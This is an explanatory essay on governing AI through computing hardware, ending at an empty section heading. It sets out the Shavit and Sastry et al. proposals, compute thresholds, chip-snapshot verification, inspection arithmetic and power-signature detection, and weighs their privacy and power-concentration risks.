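# Privacy and concentration of power in proposals to govern AI through computing power

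## What the two papers propose and what they put at risk

Compute governance means using computing hardware to carry out policy on artificial intelligence ("compute" is short for computing power). Governments have done this for some years by subsidising chip factories and, in the case of the United States, restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Some researchers propose that governments also monitor the specialised chips on which companies train AI models, so that inspectors can check whether developers have followed the rules. Such monitoring would also let somebody see into other people's computing, and possibly control it.

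Two early papers set out both the idea and its dangers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out one technical design for such checks (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind built in 2022). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more broadly what a government could do with control over chips. Their subject has since become more pressing. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such overseers would need a way to find out what AI developers are doing.

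### Why chips

An AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a request. A training run is the computation that produces these weights. Many chips process a large body of data together for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at each step. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. At that rate, Shavit estimates, ten H100s would need about a year to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^28 FLOP, which Shavit included as a projection, would take more than 300,000 H100s a year.

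In this debate, an AI chip is a high-end processor for data centres. Its main advantage over a gaming card is that it exchanges data with neighbouring chips much faster, and a large training run depends on constant exchange between chips. The H100 exchanges 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090, a top gaming card of the same period.

Once the training run is over, the hardware matters much less. The weights are a file, and anyone who steals it or downloads a published version can copy it. Running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, takes perhaps a few dozen chips for a single copy. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI cannot by themselves prevent the most serious harms, because nobody could find every place where a copy is running. Some rules have to apply earlier, during training, while the developer still needs a building full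 of chips.

Chips are also the input to training that a government can most easily get hold of. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which spreads at almost no cost; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. For compute, Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make control more feasible:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone has switched on the cooling, and the largest data centres cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars.
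- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can shut other people out, in the crudest case by unplugging it.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up the speed, memory and bandwidth of each type.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. At the time of the paper one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market in designing graphics processors for data centres.

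These properties let a government learn roughly where the chips are and who has them, but not what they are being used for. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware, and differ at most in the code and the data. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since the same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and both papers cite as encouraging that inspection has more or less worked there for decades. But nuclear inspectors can physically measure how enriched uranium is. The corresponding evidence for a training run is in the code, the data and the weights, which the owner most wants to keep secret, so a proposal about hardware quickly becomes an argument about privacy.

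### A design and a survey

Shavit, then at Harvard, wrote the 2023 paper alone, and it addresses a narrow problem. A Verifier wants to know whether a Prover, which trains AI models, has kept to agreed rules on training. The Verifier may be a national regulator checking domestic companies, or a foreign government or international body checking compliance with a treaty. Shavit assumes that the Prover will cheat if it can still appear compliant, and that it may have the help of a state's hackers. He looks for the smallest set of actions that the Verifier must demand to catch a violation with high probability. In outline, chips would store occasional fingerprints of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would check these against the developer's records of its training runs.

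The design leaves open what the rules should be. A government could require reports on large training runs, ban training on code for cyberattacks, or require safety measures for any model that scores above a set level on a test of dangerous skills. Checking compliance with several of these rules would require examining the content of a run as well as counting its operations. Shavit says that the paper is a high-level design with open technical problems, and that some of them may prove unsolvable.

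One argument for such a system is that the alternative may be harsher. In October 2022 the United States stopped selling high-performance chips to China, partly out of concern that buyers would use them for weapons or human rights abuses. A government that cannot tell good uses from bad ones can do little except deny the chips for both. Shavit suggests that some of those sales might resume if the two countries could agree on permitted uses and verify them. Monitoring should therefore be compared with export bans as well as with having no controls.

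Sastry and colleagues published their survey on 14 February 2024. It has nineteen authors, from universities, research institutes and industry, among them the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and five people then at OpenAI. They sort the options by the capacity that each would give a government:

| Capacity | What it means | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowing who develops and uses advanced AI | Reports from cloud companies; an international register of AI chips; monitoring of workloads |
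| Allocation | Influencing who gets compute, and for what | Subsidies for beneficial research; access for poorer countries; a joint international project |
| Enforcement | Responding when someone breaks a rule | Limits on linking chips together; remote disabling; shared control over the start of a training run |

The authors write that they differ considerably over which of these measures, if any, would be desirable, and that being an author does not imply agreement with every claim. Four of them, including Heim and Anderljung, also wrote a shorter summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. That summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, acknowledges that having OpenAI staff among the authors naturally raises the worry of a bias towards AI developers, and calls this suspicion "healthy". The possible bias is relevant wherever the survey discusses rules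 that could shut out a developer's competitors.

The two papers are also not fully independent of each other. Shavit thanks six of the survey's nineteen authors for feedback, and the survey also acknowledges Shavit. Because both papers come from one circle of researchers, their agreement on a point, such as that governments can leave consumer devices alone, is weak evidence that outsiders would be satisfied.

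### Three different harms

People who object to "surveillance" of AI chips may be worried about the exposure of personal information, the leakage of commercial or strategic secrets, or the concentration of power. These harms affect different people, and a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

Exposing personal information harms individuals. Sastry and colleagues observe that people now conduct much of their social, political and medical lives through computers, so almost any monitoring of computation could reveal something private. For example, they note that if cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had to report how customers use it, the reports could disclose sensitive facts about a person or a firm. They add that most of the visibility measures are aimed at corporate developers, not consumers. This somewhat reduces the risk to individuals, but a company's machines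 can hold data about many people who have never rented computing power. If a developer trains a model on its users' conversations, an inspector who reads the training data will also read those conversations.

Leaks of AI developers' secrets can harm companies, states and the public. Developers increasingly conceal how much compute went into their flagship models, and some of the details a regulator might ask for are known to only a few employees. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the compute figure, from which a competitor or a rival state could work out how much it would need to invest to match the model. A regulator that gathered such figures from every leading developer would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and even an official who left for a job in industry would take valuable knowledge with them. Leaked information about how to build a dangerous model may also help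 others build it, which is what the rules exist to prevent.

Concentration of power can do harm even if no information leaks. One example is regulatory capture. As governments gain control over the compute that matters for AI, powerful actors, including corporations, may try to use state authority for their own ends. Sastry and colleagues draw on historical and political research on how centralised power has suppressed dissent, entrenched inequality and led to bad economic decisions. A month later, three of them warned more bluntly of abuse by regulators, governments and companies in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), and of officials who would see new openings for "corrupt or power-seeking behavior".

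The survey itself blurs these harms at one point. It expresses hope for technology that would tell a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps in a single bit, and predicts that this would reduce the scope for "surveillance (and therefore concentration of power)". Less surveillance does reduce the power that comes from information, but it leaves the power to refuse permission intact. A regulator that receives one bit about each training run learns almost nothing private, but if every run needs its approval, it can still refuse people it dislikes. The remedies can also conflict. Dividing the decision among several parties makes it harder for one of them to abuse it, but each party then needs enough information about the run to vote sensibly, so a secret could leak from more places.

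### Where the authors start from

Under Shavit's definition of the problem, a solution must not carry a high risk of leaking the Prover's weights, training data or training settings. The scheme excludes personal computers. Shavit concedes that people could misuse small models, or copies of large ones, on ordinary machines, but regards the surveillance needed to stop them as "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit also sees an advantage in being unable to police small-scale training, because this limits how far an authoritarian Verifier could overreach.

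The paper offers less on concentration of power. Shavit calls the framework "fundamentally non-coercive" because it works only as long as the Prover consents and takes part, much as countries do in arms control. That description is fair for sovereign states, but it is harder to accept for a company under its own government, where Shavit envisages regulators who can impose civil and criminal penalties, and where refusing to cooperate would itself count as a sign of guilt.

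Sastry and colleagues are more ambivalent. They call compute governance a "double-edged sword" that can serve widely shared aims such as safety, but that governments can also use to infringe civil liberties, prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes. They recommend guardrails, including an exemption for small-scale computing, but leave open who should be in charge. They use "policymaker" to cover governments, company executives, standards bodies and international coalitions, and describe these authorities as "ideally legitimate", so a good deal depends on whether they are legitimate in practice.

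Shavit and Sastry and colleagues also disagree implicitly about how concentrated power already is. Shavit thinks ordinary citizens should worry about private companies that own large numbers of AI chips without public oversight, and presents monitoring as a check on them. Sastry and colleagues write that control over computation is "fairly widely distributed", so central authority over it would be a new danger, although they also note that a handful of firms dominate the supply of AI chips and large data centres. More recent figures support Shavit's description, at least for the largest systems. An expert study for the UN, reported by GDN Online in July 2026, found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, and China 15%. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Guterres as warning that power is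 moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". A powerful regulator would still be a risk, but leaving the chips unmonitored also leaves a great deal of power in few hands.

Anyone judging a particular scheme can start with three questions. Whose computing does it cover, and will that change as chips become cheaper and more powerful? Does the inspector learn the number of chips, the name of a customer, only a yes or no, or the data itself? Who can approve, forbid or shut down a training run, and who can overrule them?

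## Deciding whose computing is covered

Both papers try to protect privacy first by exempting ordinary computers. Shavit suggests also exempting the few individuals who buy data-centre AI chips for themselves, as long as they own only a small fraction of the total. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer devices and chips unrelated to AI from many of the measures they discuss.

They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, a category that includes the processors in new phones, and less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. A regulator could therefore monitor every AI chip without looking at a single phone or laptop. The figures are less reassuring about how much of people's lives the monitoring could still cover. A count of chips treats a washing machine's controller the same as an H100, and most AI computing goes into answering users'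 requests, so a small number of chips handle much of what individuals type.

AI's share of advanced chips has probably grown since 2022. *Data Insights*, a series from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Part of that growth comes from better chips rather than more chips. But Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 AI processors called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the quarter before. Even if AI chips had become ten times as common relative to other chips, they would still be about 1 in 40,000, so the case for exempting home devices does not depend on the exact share.

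### Identifying the largest customers

Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a list of chip owners would not show who is training what. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, borrowed from banking, obliges the cloud company to identify anyone who buys a very large amount of compute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, directed the US Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreign customers who buy enough compute to train a model using 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues expect a KYC rule to impose almost no privacy burden on consumers, because it applies only to direct buyers of compute, not to people who use an app that runs on rented chips. The cloud company could rely largely on records it already keeps, such as chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips are networked.

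Sastry and colleagues write that reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, which only large companies could pay. The calculation in their footnote, however, is for a smaller run, OpenAI's GPT-4, which they put at about 2 × 10^25 operations. They assume that an H100, which performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, achieves 30% of that rate in training, or about 1.07 × 10^18 operations an hour. GPT-4 would then take about 19 million chip-hours, which cost $105 million at $5.60 each. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 94 million chip-hours and cost about $520 million. "At least $100 million" is still true, but it understates how much the threshold excluded smaller players.

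A threshold set at a fixed number of operations excludes smaller companies less reliably each year, because the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, according to Sastry and colleagues. At that pace, the $520 million run would cost between $200 million and $240 million at the end of 2026, though rental prices also depend on how scarce chips are. A developer may pay much less than these prices suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that the run used roughly 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $190 million using the 2024 inputs. Both the compute estimate and the comparison are rough, but a fixed number of operations clearly does not correspond to a fixed size of company.

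### Thresholds that catch more each year

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the worry that a KYC threshold that looks high today will eventually cover a sizable part of the AI industry. When they wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25, and estimated that two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, exceeded 10^26. The median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 in its more cautious scenario for 2030 and 528 in its more aggressive one. These projections include only notable, publicly announced models.

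The 33 models came from only a dozen companies, and none came from an individual or a university. The companies included the start-ups Inflection and Mistral and the oil company Aramco. The list is consistent with Sastry and colleagues' claim that no start-up would operate at 10^26, but some start-ups had already passed 10^25.

The EU AI Act uses that lower figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to carry out safety evaluations. The European Commission must publish and update a list of such models, and a developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. In the United States, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but California's SB 53 now requires transparency and incident reports from developers who train above 10^26. *Does Distributed Training Undermine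 Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a much stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The last column below applies the 2024 survey's prices to each threshold.

| Rule | Training compute (operations) | Status | Approximate cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked | $520 million, or $520,000 |
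| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | $52 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | $520 million |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | Monitoring from 10^22, ban above 10^24 | Proposal | $52,000 and $5.2 million |

The proposed treaty would monitor even training runs that a university department could afford, and it would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. These rules might still spare home computers, but they would cover more than industrial computing. Some people support compute governance because it affects only a few giant companies, but whether that is true depends on the thresholds in each proposal.

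Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review thresholds at least once a year. A review can correct a threshold that has become too strict. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If a regulator raises the threshold to keep the number of covered companies small, it will exempt models as capable as those it once thought worth checking. A high threshold can also miss important models from the start. Rahman cites an Epoch AI estimate that puts GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold.

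### Howard's objection

The exemption is only safe if nobody can train a powerful model on the exempt machines. Howard (2023), a co-founder of the deep learning research and teaching group fast.ai, disputed this premise in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard pointed out that gamers use the same kind of graphics processor as AI developers use for training, and that gaming machines then had more computing capacity than AI did. Volunteers already lend their home computers to scientific projects such as Folding@Home, and gamers around the world could likewise install a small program and train a model together.

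If that works, Howard argues, a government that wants to control training has to control personal computers as well. It also has to make every chipmaker build in the monitoring, since otherwise everyone who wanted to avoid it would buy from the one company that left it out. Howard quotes Shavit's ethical objection to policing people's computers, and answers that an effective scheme would need exactly this. (Howard also argues that licensing entrenches large companies, which is a separate objection.)

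Howard applies the quotation to a case it does not quite fit. Shavit was writing about the misuse of small or copied models, while Howard is talking about large-scale training, for which Shavit considered data-centre chips effectively necessary. They agree that monitoring everyone's computer would be wrong but disagree about engineering.

Neither paper ruled out Howard's argument on engineering grounds. Shavit cited research suggesting that consumer chips could handle large-scale training, though it would be substantially slower and more expensive. Sastry and colleagues called massively decentralised training infeasible at the time, but knew of no fundamental reason it would remain so. In 2026, Rahman found through modelling that training across many sites had become feasible enough to threaten rules that rely on finding large clusters, although it remained much less efficient than training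 in one place. I don't think this proves Howard's conclusion.

Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and registration of clusters above set limits. None of these measures requires a monitor in every home.

### What to do if the boundary fails

Shavit and Sastry and colleagues (2024) would respond differently if exempt machines became powerful enough to matter. Sastry and colleagues would mostly keep the exemption. They note that controls on ordinary chips would be much harder to apply, because the supply chain is far less concentrated, and that the burden on privacy and economic growth, and the centralisation of power, would be too great. Governments would have to rely more on other policy tools. Meanwhile, they could direct the powerful chips they control towards defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered pathogens, before similar abilities reach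 everybody else.

This reply depends on the most advanced models staying ahead of the rest. The compute needed for any particular ability falls over time, but the most capable models keep requiring more, so dangerous abilities should appear first in the large data centres that regulators can see. Defenders then have time to prepare before those abilities spread. In cybersecurity, that may not be long. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind closed ones. Half a year is enough to repair much software, but probably not to rebuild a country's defences against pandemics.

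The fallback is also close to what Howard wanted from the start. He would regulate harmful applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers, which he considers a much smaller job than restricting all the world's computers. The remaining dispute is whether governments should also check training in the meantime.

Shavit is more willing to widen coverage. In an appendix, he suggests that as training becomes more efficient, a Verifier could gradually extend enforcement to smaller quantities of AI chips. If large-scale training on consumer chips became practical, governments might look for undeclared data centres, regulate the high-capacity switches that connect chips, or retrofit consumer chips so that inspectors could monitor them too. He may mean only consumer chips gathered into a large cluster, but he does not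 say so. Howard predicted this expansion, which is hard to reconcile with Shavit's promise to leave personal devices alone.

The number of inspections required would slow such an expansion. Smaller runs use fewer chips, so inspectors have to sample more of the world's stock to find one that was used. For a stock of 10 million H100s, Shavit calculates that a 90% chance of catching a run within a month of its end requires about 6,000 chip inspections a year for a run slightly above 10^26 operations, 77,000 for a run of about 10^25, and 2.4 million for one the size of GPT-3. He assumes that an inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, so the largest run would require 6 inspectors and the smallest about 2,400. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

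### Other work on the same chips

Even inside the data centre, deciding what to cover is difficult. Scientists use AI chips for climate modelling and other heavy calculations, and Shavit sees no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it is training a neural network. Sastry and colleagues, however, think minimally intrusive inspections could separate frontier AI from other computing. They note, for instance, that chips answering users' requests need constant internet traffic, whereas training usually reads data stored on site. This difference helps to separate training from answering requests, but not obviously from climate modelling.

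Until somebody solves this problem, Shavit would let owners exempt some of their AI chips from monitoring. Inspectors could then confirm only that no forbidden training took place on the monitored chips. Shavit proposes that the Verifier use its leverage to bring a larger share of chips under monitoring over time. One technical option would be for every AI chip to save occasional snapshots of its memory and code, which inspectors would later sort into training and other work. This would cover the exempt chips, but it would also keep records of the climate scientists' work.

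A different extension would cover the users of AI. All the legal thresholds above concern training, but a model can now achieve more by spending longer on each request or by working as an agent with tools. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity overall. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. It finds that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them, but it rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the models itself.

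Inference oversight would undo much of the privacy protection that came from covering only a few large customers. Ansari acknowledges that monitoring each query affects users' privacy directly, unlike monitoring each training run. Know-your-customer checks would also become harder, because providers would face huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software, instead of a few customers with long jobs. A regulator could limit the intrusion by asking only how much computing each customer uses, which providers already record for billing. This would identify the heaviest users but not what they were doing, so there would be constant pressure to look at the queries. Even reading queries would leave a gap, because compact models run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see them. The regulator would see the medical questions that people put to a commercial chatbot but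 not what others asked a model on their own laptop.

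## Checking a training run without seeing its contents

Once a regulator has decided which chips to cover, it has to find out what they have been computing. Reading the code, data and weights would show this, but it would also expose trade secrets and personal information. Shavit therefore proposes leaving this material with the developer. The Verifier receives fingerprints of it, and later the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the run stayed below a limit. Parts of this system do not exist yet, including some that its privacy depends on.

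### From the chip to the trusted cluster

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights across many chips, each holding an up-to-date share throughout training. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip at random moments, on average once every ten days, and copies the chip's share of the weights to the owner's own storage. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that no other file will realistically match and that does not reveal the weights. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.

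The developer keeps a training transcript of each run, containing the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and copies of the full weights from various points during training. The same data and settings produce almost exactly the same weights each time, so a share of the weights containing millions of values is good evidence of the run that produced it. The developer reports only a hash of the transcript, which commits it to one transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will apply.

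Inspectors then choose chips at random from a directory of owners. The directory would start with the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips in 2023, and each later holder would be responsible for any chips that went missing. Inspectors check each sampled chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner who does not want inspectors in its data centre can remove any storage and send the chip to a neutral site.

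The last step takes place in a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Only the results of the checks leave it. The developer loads the real transcript, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hash. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the cluster repeats only selected stretches. It starts from one saved copy of the weights, trains on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. Small hardware variations rule out an exact match. If the transcript passes, another program checks whether the run followed the rules, for example by testing the finished model on an agreed benchmark or searching the data for cyberattack code.

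| Step | What the Verifier learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip directory | Who owns which chips | What the chips compute |
| Snapshot | A hash from a known chip | The weights |
| Transcript report | A hash that accounts for the snapshots | Data, settings and weights |
| Inspection | Serial number, stored hashes, signs of tampering | The data centre, if the chip travels to a neutral site |
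| Trusted cluster | Whether the transcript is genuine and the run followed the rules | Data, settings and weights, if the cluster is secure |

The hashes reveal slightly more than the table shows. One transcript accounts for snapshots from many chips, so a Verifier could count those chips and estimate the size of the run without seeing what any snapshot contains. A rule based on compute would require the developer to disclose the run's size anyway.

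### How many chips to inspect

The Verifier needs to find only one chip with an incriminating snapshot. Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period as:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each period.
- p is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants.
- H is the number of operations above which a run counts as large.
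- a is the number of operations that one chip performs in a day.
- T is the length of the training run in days.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots that a chip saves each day.
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days, and also the longest acceptable delay between the end of a run and its detection.

The fraction H / (aT) is the smallest number of chips that could complete the run in time. Dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip was used in the run. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that such a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Multiplying these two chances gives the probability that a single inspection finds evidence, and the logarithms convert that probability into the number of inspections needed.

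Training Chinchilla required 5.76 × 10^23 operations. An H100 performing 10^15 operations a second completes 8.64 × 10^19 a day, so a year-long run of that size needs at least 18 or 19 chips. With f = 0.1 and a period of 30 days, about 95% of those chips will have saved a snapshot. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, inspecting one chip therefore has roughly 1 chance in 5,800 of finding evidence. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors need to check about 2.3 × 5,800, or 13,300, chips a year, which is about 1,090 every 30 days and 13% of the owner's stock over the year.

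Larger runs are much easier to find. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 4,000 of the 100,000 chips, so about 60 inspections a year, or five a month, would be enough to find it. An owner could probably accept that many, especially if the chips are inspected at a neutral site.

The formula assumes that chips always run at full speed. At 30% of full speed, the figure Sastry and colleagues assume for GPT-4, the run would need more than three times as many chips, so inspectors would need to check fewer than a third as many. A snapshot taken before the run passed H doesn't prove that it did, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H. To enforce a limit strictly, the Verifier has to set H at half that limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

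Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors would be enough to monitor runs of 10^25 operations worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and the same 90% chance of detection within 30 days. That requires 232,000 inspections a year, about three times as many as for H100s, because a run fits on fewer of the faster chips. The world's stock may also grow beyond 10 million chips. The 232 inspectors would only examine chips, so checking the transcripts would require more staff, as well as clusters to run the checks on.

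### What could still leak

The hardest unsolved problem in Shavit's design is telling a genuine transcript from a forged one. The design builds on proof of learning, a 2021 technique for showing that a company trained a model itself, but later researchers produced forgeries that passed the original test. A Verifier needs a stronger test because a developer who has broken the rules knows the run's true history and may be willing to spend heavily to fake it. A satisfactory test would be cheap to run, almost never reject an honest transcript, and make forgery prohibitively expensive. No known method has been proved to do all three.

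In the meantime, Shavit suggests that Verifiers build up a collection of secret tests, as nuclear inspectors do. This might deter cheats. But honest developers accept the trusted cluster because they are promised that only agreed results will leave it, and secret tests weaken that promise because developers cannot check in advance what the tests will release.

Another difficulty is that different programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware needs a way to find them. It could save a copy of the running code with the snapshot, to be compared later with the developer's source code, but the developer may refuse to show the source code to the Verifier. Shavit also describes a more invasive variant, in which a server that the Verifier trusts checks and signs the code before the chip will run it. Apple uses a similar method to control which apps run on an iPhone. Developers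 would then need permission before running their code, rather than being inspected afterward, and the server would handle code from every developer it served.

The trusted cluster may be the weakest part. It needs hardware that can reproduce the developer's training, and each side must believe that the other has not tampered with it. Shavit expects such clusters to be hard to maintain and would like to rely on them less, for instance by having developers use their own machines to answer detailed questions about a run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar view. In principle, re-running a declared job can reveal only whether the declaration was true. But the cluster must have access to the code, and preventing leaks may require new hardware or very strict security. If governments come to lead AI development, they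 may guard that code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

Small developers also lose some of the protection that a high threshold seems to offer. A snapshot does not show whether it came from a large run or a small one, so the owner must keep and report transcripts for every run on a sampled chip. Nobody knows beforehand which chips inspectors will choose, so in practice the owner must keep them for nearly every run on the monitored chips. A hospital that trained a small model on patient records would have to keep those records until the inspection, even if it would otherwise have deleted them. Shavit hopes that researchers will find a way to prove that a chip took part only in a short run.

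### One bit, and the records around it

The trusted cluster would come close to the ideal of Sastry and colleagues, in which a regulator receives only a single bit meaning "compliant". They compare this with the information barriers used in nuclear arms control, which confirm that a warhead has its declared properties without revealing anything more about it. The comparison is encouraging because it suggests that even rival states can agree on such a device. But an AI barrier would have to run whatever test the rules require, rather than check a few physical properties as a warhead barrier does, and the rules will change as models change.

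A one-bit answer is also enough only when it is yes. After a "no", the developer will want to know why, and the regulator may have to prove its case to a court or another government. Some of the hidden material would then have to be revealed, so an innocent developer who fails the test could lose the secrecy the test was meant to protect. Shavit requires the test to accept honest transcripts with high probability but sets no figure. If inspectors checked 13,300 honest transcripts a year and the test wrongly rejected one in a thousand, about 13 would fail.

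The chip registry must reveal more than a yes-or-no answer, because inspectors need to know who owns which chips. Before any government sets up an international registry, Sastry and colleagues want to know what private interests it would affect, how corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse it, and to what extent it could leave out small users. They note that governments already track many movements of people and money. American businesses, for example, must report cash payments above $10,000. A registry limited to bulk holdings of data-centre chips would probably intrude less on private life than that rule does. The greater risk is strategic, since the registry would reveal how much computing power each company and government has, including military data centres if the agreement covered them.

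Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's records would attract spies. Someone who stole the hashes in Shavit's scheme would learn little, but the directory would be useful as it stood, and so would ordinary reports on training runs, which state the figures openly. Sastry and colleagues recommend asking for as little as possible, using secure channels and restricting who can read the answers. These precautions are sensible, but none helps much if an authorised reader is a spy.

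Sastry and colleagues are also blunter than Shavit about monitoring what chips compute. They warn that crude methods are "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights, and concede that monitoring with 2024 techniques was probably too intrusive for use between states. Even a visit to count chips might reveal other secrets.

### What regulators can measure now

Cloud companies already had some of the less intrusive evidence in 2024. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could probably use their billing, power and network records to distinguish large training runs from inference and estimate the compute involved. The companies could not check what data a customer trained on without looking at it. They also shared some customer records with outside firms, for fraud prevention and even for marketing. A duty to report chip-hours would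 therefore mostly require them to share an existing record with a new recipient.

A false alarm could still be expensive. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company might restrict a suspicious customer's computing while it investigates. If an innocent developer rented 20,000 H100s at the 2024 price of $5.60 an hour, a day's suspension would waste about $2.7 million.

Scher and Thiergart judged that most methods of verifying agreements between states needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology. A government that wanted an agreement quickly would therefore have to accept a more intrusive one. Their most promising early option is to divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and allow only slow connections between the groups. This permits text inference but makes it impractical for the groups to train a large model together.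 Inspectors would see the cabling and install cameras, but would not need to see any code. Even without a false alarm, the limits might stop innocent operators from running services that handle images or video.

Confidential computing is closer to the single-bit ideal. It uses a sealed area of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot look into, and the chip can sign a statement about which program ran there. A developer could use it to prove, without handing over the model, that it had run a particular safety test. Ansari judged in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that the technology suited checks on a single chip but was not ready to verify a full frontier run across thousands of chips. That judgement relies on an earlier source, which also reported that Nvidia planned to support larger groups of chips. Ansari says that proof-of-training methods like Shavit's still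 need research, but that inspectors could visit data centres and regulators could use billing records immediately.

Ansari also found no published error rates for detecting training from electricity use. Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported some from simulations. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm in the paper's model. The paper's detection program uses a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow the rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to conceal, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter needs only two readings a second and can sit outside the operator's control.

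Such a meter reveals how much power a facility draws and whether the load has a rhythm like that of training. It does not read code, data, weights or customers' names, so it is much less intrusive than a transcript check. It also reveals less, because the program cannot determine whether a run is large enough to break a rule or whether the data was forbidden. The method would be most useful where an operator has promised to run only inference. The results still need confirmation from real data centres, since Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a large facility and had to build their own model of inference.

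A 1% false-alarm rate is too high to justify acting on a single recording. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a facility with no hidden run would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence over time and set the combined test so that about one such facility in a thousand would trigger it. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the test raised three false alarms.

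Those averages may not protect every operator equally. Some legitimate inference, such as running a large batch of evaluations, can produce a rhythm similar to training, and a company that does this work regularly could come under suspicion repeatedly. Meter readings cannot show that the work is legitimate, so the company would have to offer more revealing evidence, such as its job records or a look at its code. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could keep a list of the harmless rhythms at each facility, but compiling it would require access to the facility's hardware.

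## Limiting the power of whoever controls the chips

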